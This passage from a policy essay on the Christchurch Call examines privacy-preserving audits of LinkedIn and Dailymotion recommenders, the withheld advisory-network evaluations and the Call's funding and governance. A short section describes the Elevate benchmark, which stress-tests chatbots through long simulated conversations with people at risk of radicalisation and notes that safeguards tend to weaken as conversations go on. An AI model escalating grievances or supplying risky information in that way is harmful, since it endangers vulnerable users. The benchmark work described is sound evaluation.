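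Ardern defended starting with research. In RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022), she said it was very hard for governments to "regulate something that is so poorly understood". This is a reasonable reply to people who wanted immediate rules, but only if the research covers the platforms that matter. Facebook, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did not join. Google owns YouTube, which Ardern had singled out.

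Then the project lost Twitter's data. Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022 and immediately dismissed Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had spoken for Twitter at the launch. Within days he laid off most of the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a collaboration with Twitter during the first phase. But *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, reports that when that phase ended on 11 November 2023, OpenMined had installed its software at two other platforms, LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, was paying for part of the work.

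The software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without receiving a copy of it. Each company loaded records from its recommender system onto a server it controlled and gave the researchers mock data with the same structure, so that they could write and test their code. The researchers then submitted a question, the code and an explanation of the method. If the company approved, the code ran on the real records and the researchers received only the result.

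Differential privacy also protected the LinkedIn results by adding random noise to each answer so that nobody could infer an individual's record. LinkedIn's staff set a "privacy budget" for each query, and a smaller budget means more noise. According to OpenDP, the project that supplied the differential privacy tools, the data consisted of about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session.

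Four researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, ran queries this way. The technical report, by Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, came out in 2024. All four later helped to write *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), which also describes the pilot and lists their affiliation as OpenMined.

### What the pilot measured

The researchers asked how LinkedIn's algorithms distribute job posts across industries and how Dailymotion's treat sexually suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

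None of these reported questions concerned terrorist or violent extremist content. The pilot showed that outsiders could query a company's data safely, but it did not test what the Call had promised to find out.

The baselines are also a problem. Wagh and colleagues compared the industries represented in LinkedIn posts with American employment statistics and found technology, finance and law over-represented by a factor of two to three. They present this as a sign that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". But LinkedIn is a networking site for professionals, and lawyers would presumably be over-represented even if it showed every post in time order. The comparison therefore reflects who uses LinkedIn at least as much as the algorithm's effects.

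Dailymotion's 75% has a similar weakness. A few popular videos take most of the audience on almost any video site, so the figure needs a comparison with what people would have watched without recommendations. LinkedIn's more even distribution does not provide that comparison, because professional posts, unlike most videos, spread through networks of contacts.

The work on suggestive videos came closest to measuring amplification. Dailymotion's records linked each video's title and tags to how heavily the algorithm recommended it, and the researchers compared this with a score for suggestiveness. Beers and Toner report that highly suggestive videos did not get disproportionate promotion. The researchers also compared how Dailymotion's different algorithms handled such videos. That comparison can show whether one algorithm promotes them more than another, but not whether either promotes them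 more than a chronological feed would. Someone could run the same analysis on extremist videos if Dailymotion had a reliable score for extremism and agreed to let the question be studied.

Everything in the pilot depended on that agreement, because companies could approve or refuse every question, as Beers and Toner point out. They add that OpenMined's future designs might include checks against a company deleting awkward records before an audit. The pilot had no such checks, so its researchers had to trust LinkedIn and Dailymotion to load complete data. Knott and colleagues had also warned in 2022 that privacy software was no substitute for talking to a company's engineers, who were mostly absent from discussions, while lawyers and policy staff attended.

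### Why rare content is harder

Extremist posts are far rarer than job posts, and differential privacy hides rare things well. An illustrative example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a researcher asks how many rows in a dataset have a certain property, and that adding or removing one person's data can change the answer by at most 1. This maximum change is the query's sensitivity. A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is the sensitivity divided by the privacy budget. With a budget of 0.1:

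scale = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

standard deviation = √2 × 10 ≈ 14

An error of 14 is trivial when the true count is a million job posts, but it ruins the answer when the true count is 20 extremist posts. The researcher would then receive a number between −10 and 50 about 95% of the time, and a negative number about one time in fifteen. The noise could easily hide a change in the algorithm that doubled the exposure from 20 to 40.

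Real data can make this worse. Each LinkedIn row covered one session, and one person may have many. If the privacy guarantee has to cover everything a person did over 50 sessions, the sensitivity could rise to 50 and the standard deviation to about 700.

The method can still be useful for extremist content. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 would cut the noise tenfold, and a very large platform might record tens of thousands of views of extremist posts in a year, far more than the noise. But the company sets the budget, so it decides how precisely outsiders can measure rare harms.

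The researchers had a related problem even with ordinary content. Wagh and colleagues write that LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and cleaner than the real data, which had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data failed on the real records, and the researchers had to learn about those records through repeated requests. Extremist content would mostly be in the long tails of the real data.

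### After the first phase

The technical report suggested studying more platforms, tracking content as it moves between them, and adding other data to show real-world effects. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) described a hope of turning the project into a global research network. But the social media audits that Wagh and colleagues presented in November 2025 were still the LinkedIn and Dailymotion ones from two years earlier. The Christchurch Call Foundation, the charity that has coordinated the Call since 2024, joined ROOST, a group that makes free safety tools. The foundation's announcement listed "trusted information sharing about algorithms" to steer users away from extremist content as one of the aims, but gave no measurements or targets.

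Outside the Call, the European Union's Digital Services Act has made some of this compulsory. The largest platforms must pay for independent audits every year and give data to approved researchers studying systemic risks. They must also offer users a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. That could help a good deal with the baseline problem, since researchers could compare the personalised feed with an unprofiled one on the same platform. They would still need to be careful, because people who choose the unprofiled feed may differ from those who do not.

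Researchers without access to company data usually set up test accounts and record what a platform shows them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) is one such study, of how feeds change as the platform learns about a user. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the platform's code instead. Test accounts can show what a feed offers a particular kind of user, and code can show the ranking rules, but neither method measures what millions of real people saw.

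The results may not last, either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only for a short time. Platforms change their systems constantly, so a single audit cannot show that amplification has fallen since 2019. Showing that would require repeated measurements, started early and compared against the same baseline, but Knott and colleagues found very little public information of any kind in 2022.

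### A benchmark for chatbots

The Foundation has since begun testing AI chatbots. Earlier in 2026, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice announced a benchmark that the Foundation was building with Digital Public Square, another non-profit, and promised results by the end of the year. The benchmark has now appeared under the name Elevate. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, published on 18 November, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed the Foundation's Mackenzie Rice about its tests of 11 chatbots.

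The developers write opening messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and experts check that they are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, because safeguards tend to weaken as conversations go on. In some scenarios the user wants information, and the chatbot must recognise the risk and decline to answer fully. In others the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid making it more extreme. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges decide that it failed.

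Jankowicz asked how the benchmark separates someone who is venting from someone on a path to violence, since critics would call this censorship. Rice said that the Foundation's evaluators had disagreed about where to draw the line, so it had not required unanimity, and that she did not think the first version was perfect. Her answer is franker than most of the Call's earlier answers about definitions, although majority voting decides individual cases without establishing a general rule for where the line should be.

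Elevate tests what a chatbot writes in reply to a user, not what a recommender system shows people who never asked for it. Testing a chatbot is also much easier, since anyone can talk to a public chatbot, while Google holds the records of what YouTube recommends.

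## 2021 to 2026: The voluntary model and the advisory network's independence

Google and Facebook could stay out of the Call's research on algorithms because nobody can force the pledge's supporters to do anything. The founders chose that design, and Paul Ash, who coordinated the Call for the New Zealand government, explained why at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in December 2021. He said the Call was neither a treaty nor an institution, so it had to "keep delivering impact and value" for its members to see a benefit in staying.

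### Accountability by persuasion

Ash expected supporters to "encourage each other effectively" to keep their promises. He thought that when work stalled, a phone call from a leader could restart it where a public fight over competing regulations might not. Ardern's call to YouTube's chief executive about the gunman's viewing was this kind of diplomacy. It can be quick, but outsiders cannot check what anyone promised, and it depends on a leader who cares enough to call.

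Anjum Rahman, then a co-chair of the advisory network, asked on the same panel what the consequences would be for members who did not keep their commitments. She thought persuasion was useful but said the Call would at some point have to consider "further action" against a platform or country that kept failing, though what action was still being debated. She also wanted independent audits of the effects of algorithms rather than their code. Civil society had few ways of its own to apply pressure. One was through domestic lawmaking, and she credited the network's submissions with the removal of a provision on upload filters from a New Zealand bill.

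Another panellist, Erin Saltman of GIFCT, described a voluntary body with more leverage. She said that GIFCT, the industry forum that runs the shared database of hashes, required members to publish a transparency report at least once a year. At least four companies had written their first one in order to join. A voluntary scheme can therefore change what companies do if they want to join and it enforces its conditions for membership. The Call had no comparable entry test, and Ash said its organisers were still "working out ways" to ensure that newcomers were fully signed up to its principles.

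The Christchurch Call also had no independent check on its existing supporters. In the Christchurch Call community consultation, a year and a half after the launch, New Zealand and France asked supporters how they were carrying out their commitments. Governments and companies are not the best judges of their own compliance, and in 2022 the advisory network began its own evaluation.

In *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, the network's co-chairs, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, praised that September's leaders' summit in New York for treating civil society as an equal, but wanted the same treatment when the Call made decisions. They asked for a bigger part in crisis response, where companies decide within hours which videos and manifestos to remove, and for an assessment of how the crisis protocols affect human rights at each stage. They welcomed Ardern's new research project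 on algorithms but asked how its findings would change policy, and which content it would examine given that nobody had agreed on a definition. InternetNZ, a member of the network, said in *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* that governments and technology companies had "a lot more to do".

### The unpublished evaluations

The evaluation covered a small number of governments and companies. Badii and colleagues gave its first findings in general terms, without naming any government or company. They wrote that supporters needed to connect their policies and regulations more closely to the Call, show clearer evidence that they had checked how their actions affected human rights, and engage civil society more meaningfully. The diplomatic wording suggests that the network had trouble finding signs that the pledge had changed these supporters' behaviour.

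The Internet Governance Project, the Georgia Tech group that had criticised the pledge in Paris and then spent three years in the network, described what happened next. The network surveyed supporters and did desk research on their compliance. After it sent the finished reports to governments, government and company staff more senior than those previously involved in the evaluation sent objections to the Call's secretariat, and the network came under strong pressure not to publish. It heard that if it did, some countries would refuse to deal with it in future, while relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members then voted to withhold the reports.

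The Project left the network on 9 November 2023. It called the network's independence "fatally compromised" and said it could not justify more work on a process that offered "only the appearance of accountability and input". It said some governments did not want independent advice if it was critical. Its sharpest complaint was that too many fellow members preferred to "withhold criticism to maintain privileged access" to policymakers. It also said it respected the good faith of France and New Zealand, but most people who later quoted the statement left this out.

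This is one side's account, given by a group explaining its resignation, and the Project did not identify who delivered the warning. Part of the background matches an official paper written a few months earlier. In the *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the then prime minister, Chris Hipkins, told his ministers that it could be "challenging" to build enough trust within the network for members to develop and share advice. According to the same paper, New Zealand and France supported the network's part-time administrator. It was awkward for a watchdog to rely for staff on two of the governments it was assessing, but there is no evidence that this swayed the vote.

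The members who voted against publication had a reasonable argument, because their job was to advise and an adviser has no influence over a government that refuses to meet them. But after the decision, every supporter knew it could block an unfavourable assessment by threatening to stop talking. The main consequence of breaking a promise under the Call is embarrassment, and the network gave up its best means of causing it.

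The network had been bolder before. In November 2020, according to an Access Now announcement, members publicly called on European governments to uphold the Call in their policies on extremist content. But that appeal concerned measures not yet adopted, and it is easier to lobby a government over a draft than to judge its record publicly.

The network published at least part of its evaluation. A New Zealand library lists the Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023), a 20-page document about a "pilot evaluation" of a selective sample of supporters. The catalogue's extract from the executive summary names no government or company, and it does not settle whether the document contains the individual assessments that members had voted to withhold. The extract describes the Call as "an influential global convening body", but the Project's founder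 gave a very different verdict a few months later.

### The story reaches New Zealand

That founder, Milton Mueller, told New Zealand radio in April 2024 that India was not honouring its commitments (Newstalk ZB, *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'*, 2024). He said Indian officials "really didn't seem to have much of an official commitment" to the Call, "so we simply wrote that up". India's place in the Call had already worried EFF in 2019.

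Hanne, writing for the Free Speech Union, retold Mueller's interview and added that the reports also criticised Canada and that the reviewers had been "indirectly threatened". He also went further than the Project's own statement. He wrote that the Call had suppressed the work of an independent auditor, but the Project belonged to the network, whose members took the vote. He concluded that none of the Call's international partners were honouring their pledges, but the sample was too small to establish that.

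Hipkins, by then leader of the opposition, told Newshub that the government needed to "continue to show leadership" on the Call and that its future support should depend on the outcomes it wanted. His quoted remarks did not address the withheld reports, although he had been prime minister when the Project walked out.

The network, the secretariat and Ardern are not known to have replied to the Project's account. Ardern had been the prime minister's special envoy for the Call since April 2023, and the Christchurch Call Advisory Network had "wholeheartedly" supported her appointment. Her job was to deal with heads of government and with leaders in industry and civil society, so it covered a dispute between governments and the network. The Project did not accuse her of anything, and its statement does not show that she knew of the warning. Her account would still be useful, because the network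 was her government's response to the complaints about consultation in 2019.

### From envoy to patron

Two weeks after the radio story, the new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, announced that New Zealand would stop paying for the Call. Luxon and Macron said in *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* that public funding would end on 30 June 2024 and that a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would run the secretariat from the next day. Ardern's term as envoy also ended on 30 June. She became the Foundation's patron, responsible for promoting the Call and keeping leaders talking to one another. Neither role was salaried, though the Call's budget had covered her travel and staff support as envoy.

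Ardern presented the change as her own advice. In RNZ's *Christchurch Call to continue as charity* (2024), she said that the secretariat had to leave the prime minister's department for the Call "to be a truly multi stakeholder body", meaning one run jointly by governments, companies and civil society. Pearse, in *NZ and France create Christchurch Call Foundation*, also reported her saying that the Call had helped establish a response model that had since been activated more than 300 times in more than 40 countries. The number of activations does not measure how much footage stayed online.

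Luxon called the move from taxpayer to donor funding the natural next step after five years, according to Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future* (2024). There is some support for this in Hipkins's Cabinet paper, written before the change of government, which already included finding long-term funding among the aims of Ardern's work with officials. The Call's leaders also endorsed a "resilient Secretariat" that November. The move was also convenient for a coalition whose junior partner David Seymour had accused Ardern of "ineffectually grandstanding" over the Call.

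Rachel Wolbers, who used to work for the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was more enthusiastic in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* (2024). She argued that a charity would be harder for governments to dominate, and that companies would take the Call more seriously if they had to help pay for it. She thought this would also separate the free-riders from those who wanted reform. She acknowledged the limits, noting that Meta had given the Oversight Board more than $280 million and had followed its recommendations 71% of the time.

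She could make more use of that figure in her argument. Outsiders can discuss whether 71% is good enough because somebody measured it. The Call has no equivalent number, and the network's reports on individual supporters would have been a start. Company money also creates dependence, as EFF had complained about GIFCT in 2019. A charity that depends on donations from Meta and Microsoft, both of which Wolbers named as contributors, may find it as hard to publish a harsh report on Meta as the network found it to publish one on India.

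Badiei, a former co-chair of the network, wanted the Foundation's rules to give civil society a defined role, including a formal commitment to engage with the network and a say in electing the board. She thought the choice between government and private control missed the point. Her model was ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. ICANN worked under a contract with the American government until October 2016, but its bylaws gave each group of participants a defined role, and those groups help choose its board. She recalled from her time there that, without such rules, others could easily set civil society's voice aside.

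Her proposal addresses the weakness that the 2023 episode exposed, because a right written into the rules is harder to withdraw than an official's goodwill. A government could still leave after a bad review, but the right could keep that government's displeasure from determining whether the review was published.

The Taxpayers' Union, a New Zealand group that campaigns against public spending, wanted the government out of the Call altogether. In its *Luxon Must Rule Out Taxpayer Funding For “fatally Compromised” Christchurch Call*, James Ross said that the Call should not get "another cent" until it had "got its act together". It is reasonable to ask for results before paying more. But Ross was wrong to say that the network had pressured its advisers, since the network was the one under pressure. The Project's complaint also doesn't support his claim that the Call seemed to want only to kill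 off free expression. The Project complained that governments were ignoring commitments that include protecting free expression.

Abdur Razzaq of the Federation of Islamic Associations defended the Call on air against the host Andrew Dickens, who said it had produced only "gasbagging". "What metrics are you using?" Razzaq asked. He pointed to the quicker removal of the Buffalo video and to the 56 governments and 19 technology companies that had joined, and asked why they would join if it was all talk. One possible reason is that members give up very little by joining. The quicker removal is better evidence, although copies of the video kept circulating. Razzaq also told Dickens to read the Call's reports before criticising it. That was good advice, but the public could not read the reports that tested governments' compliance.

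### The Foundation's money and trustees

The Foundation launched with no employees and with pledges from "members of the Call Community and philanthropic donors". Chris Lynch Media's *Questions loom over Christchurch Call’s future as new foundation launches* pointed out that the Foundation did not name them.

The foundation has since found funding. It received NZ$3.72 million in the year to March 2025 and spent NZ$2.25 million, according to the Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. One confirmed donor is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. Carnegie's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a 12-month grant in December 2024 to support the launch and a 24-month grant in March 2026 to expand the work, without giving amounts. The description of the first grant includes efforts to prevent "disinformation-driven violent extremism". This is much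 narrower than disinformation in general, but critics of Ardern's 2022 speech were worried by this kind of link between disinformation and violent extremism.

Ash became the chief executive. The public register restricts the details of the charity's officers, so it does not show who the trustees are or whether the Call's members helped choose them. The organisation asks technology companies for transparency and could easily disclose more about itself.

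### Cooperation and law

Some critics doubt that the Call made much difference even where things improved. Bronwyn Howell argued in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, published in March 2024 by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that the real gains had come largely from the platforms. For example, the Call promoted a tool for smaller platforms that Google had developed. Howell thought it "highly likely" that such tools would have existed anyway.

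We can't know what would have happened after 2019 without the Call. But Dina Hussein of Facebook told the IGF session that the Call had changed how her company gathered outside advice, and that feedback from it now went into the company's internal plans. Her statement is some evidence of the Call's influence, though limited, because companies have reasons to speak well of voluntary schemes they belong to.

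Lynch (2024) asked 12 organisations listed on the Call's website how effective it had been, and only UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and educational agency, answered. Its freedom of expression specialist, Guilherme Canela, said that the Call had set the agenda for debates on governing platforms and had helped UNESCO develop its own guidelines. He added that the Call's central demands, such as transparency from companies, were now a key element of national and international policy. If he is right, the Call's promises may matter most where they have since become compulsory.

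The Call never ruled out legislation, and DPMC's Cabinet paper suggested that regulators might accept the Call's protocols and tools as ways for companies to reduce risk under the European Union's Digital Services Act. That would be a sensible division of labour, since companies would then have a legal reason to use what they had helped to design.

Rahman, who asked in 2021 what would happen to a company that broke its word, has also moved towards legislation. On 24 August 2026 the New Zealand government announced an Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill. In Tāhono Trust and Amnesty International Aotearoa New Zealand's *Keeping people safe online* (2026), Rahman, speaking for the trust, said that campaigners had long wanted a duty of care on technology companies, independent oversight and penalties for non-compliance. The two groups were pleased that the bill appeared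 to include these measures, but wanted them to protect everyone, not only children. They opposed its ban on social media for under-16s, which they thought treated a symptom.

Binding rules have their own problems. Speaking to Newstalk ZB in 2024, technology commentator Paul Spain cited Australia's dispute with X over the Sydney bishop footage, in which a federal court had just rebuked the authorities. He feared that the Call could end up encouraging governments to hide things people should be able to share. A voluntary scheme can also bring together companies and governments from dozens of countries, while each legislature can bind only those within its jurisdiction.

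A law on platforms would leave another gap, because the bill that Rahman wants to extend places duties on companies, whereas the Call also contains promises by governments. India's alleged failure concerned those promises, and no New Zealand or European law will make India keep them. Publicity is still about the only sanction available against governments, so the unpublished assessments are a bigger loss than they would be if the Call dealt only with companies.

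In October, Ash (2026) warned in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* that places where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can work together over time were disappearing as money and attention moved to artificial intelligence. He argued for cooperation because the problems were too complex for any one group and people who disagree need somewhere to do so constructively. His best example was the crisis response protocol, which members of the Call developed together.

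Ash's example is a good one because taking down an attacker's video quickly requires people in many countries and companies who already know whom to contact, and a law cannot create those relationships by itself. He did not argue against regulation, but he chose the part of the Call where governments and companies most want the same thing. Cooperation is much harder when a supporter would rather ignore its promise, and he did not say what should happen then.

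The question came up again after the Project left, when the publication that later carried Ash's essay ran an article in October 2024 urging the Call's signatories to honour their human rights commitments in the Middle East. The pledge has no procedure for deciding such a complaint, and Ash's essay did not propose one.
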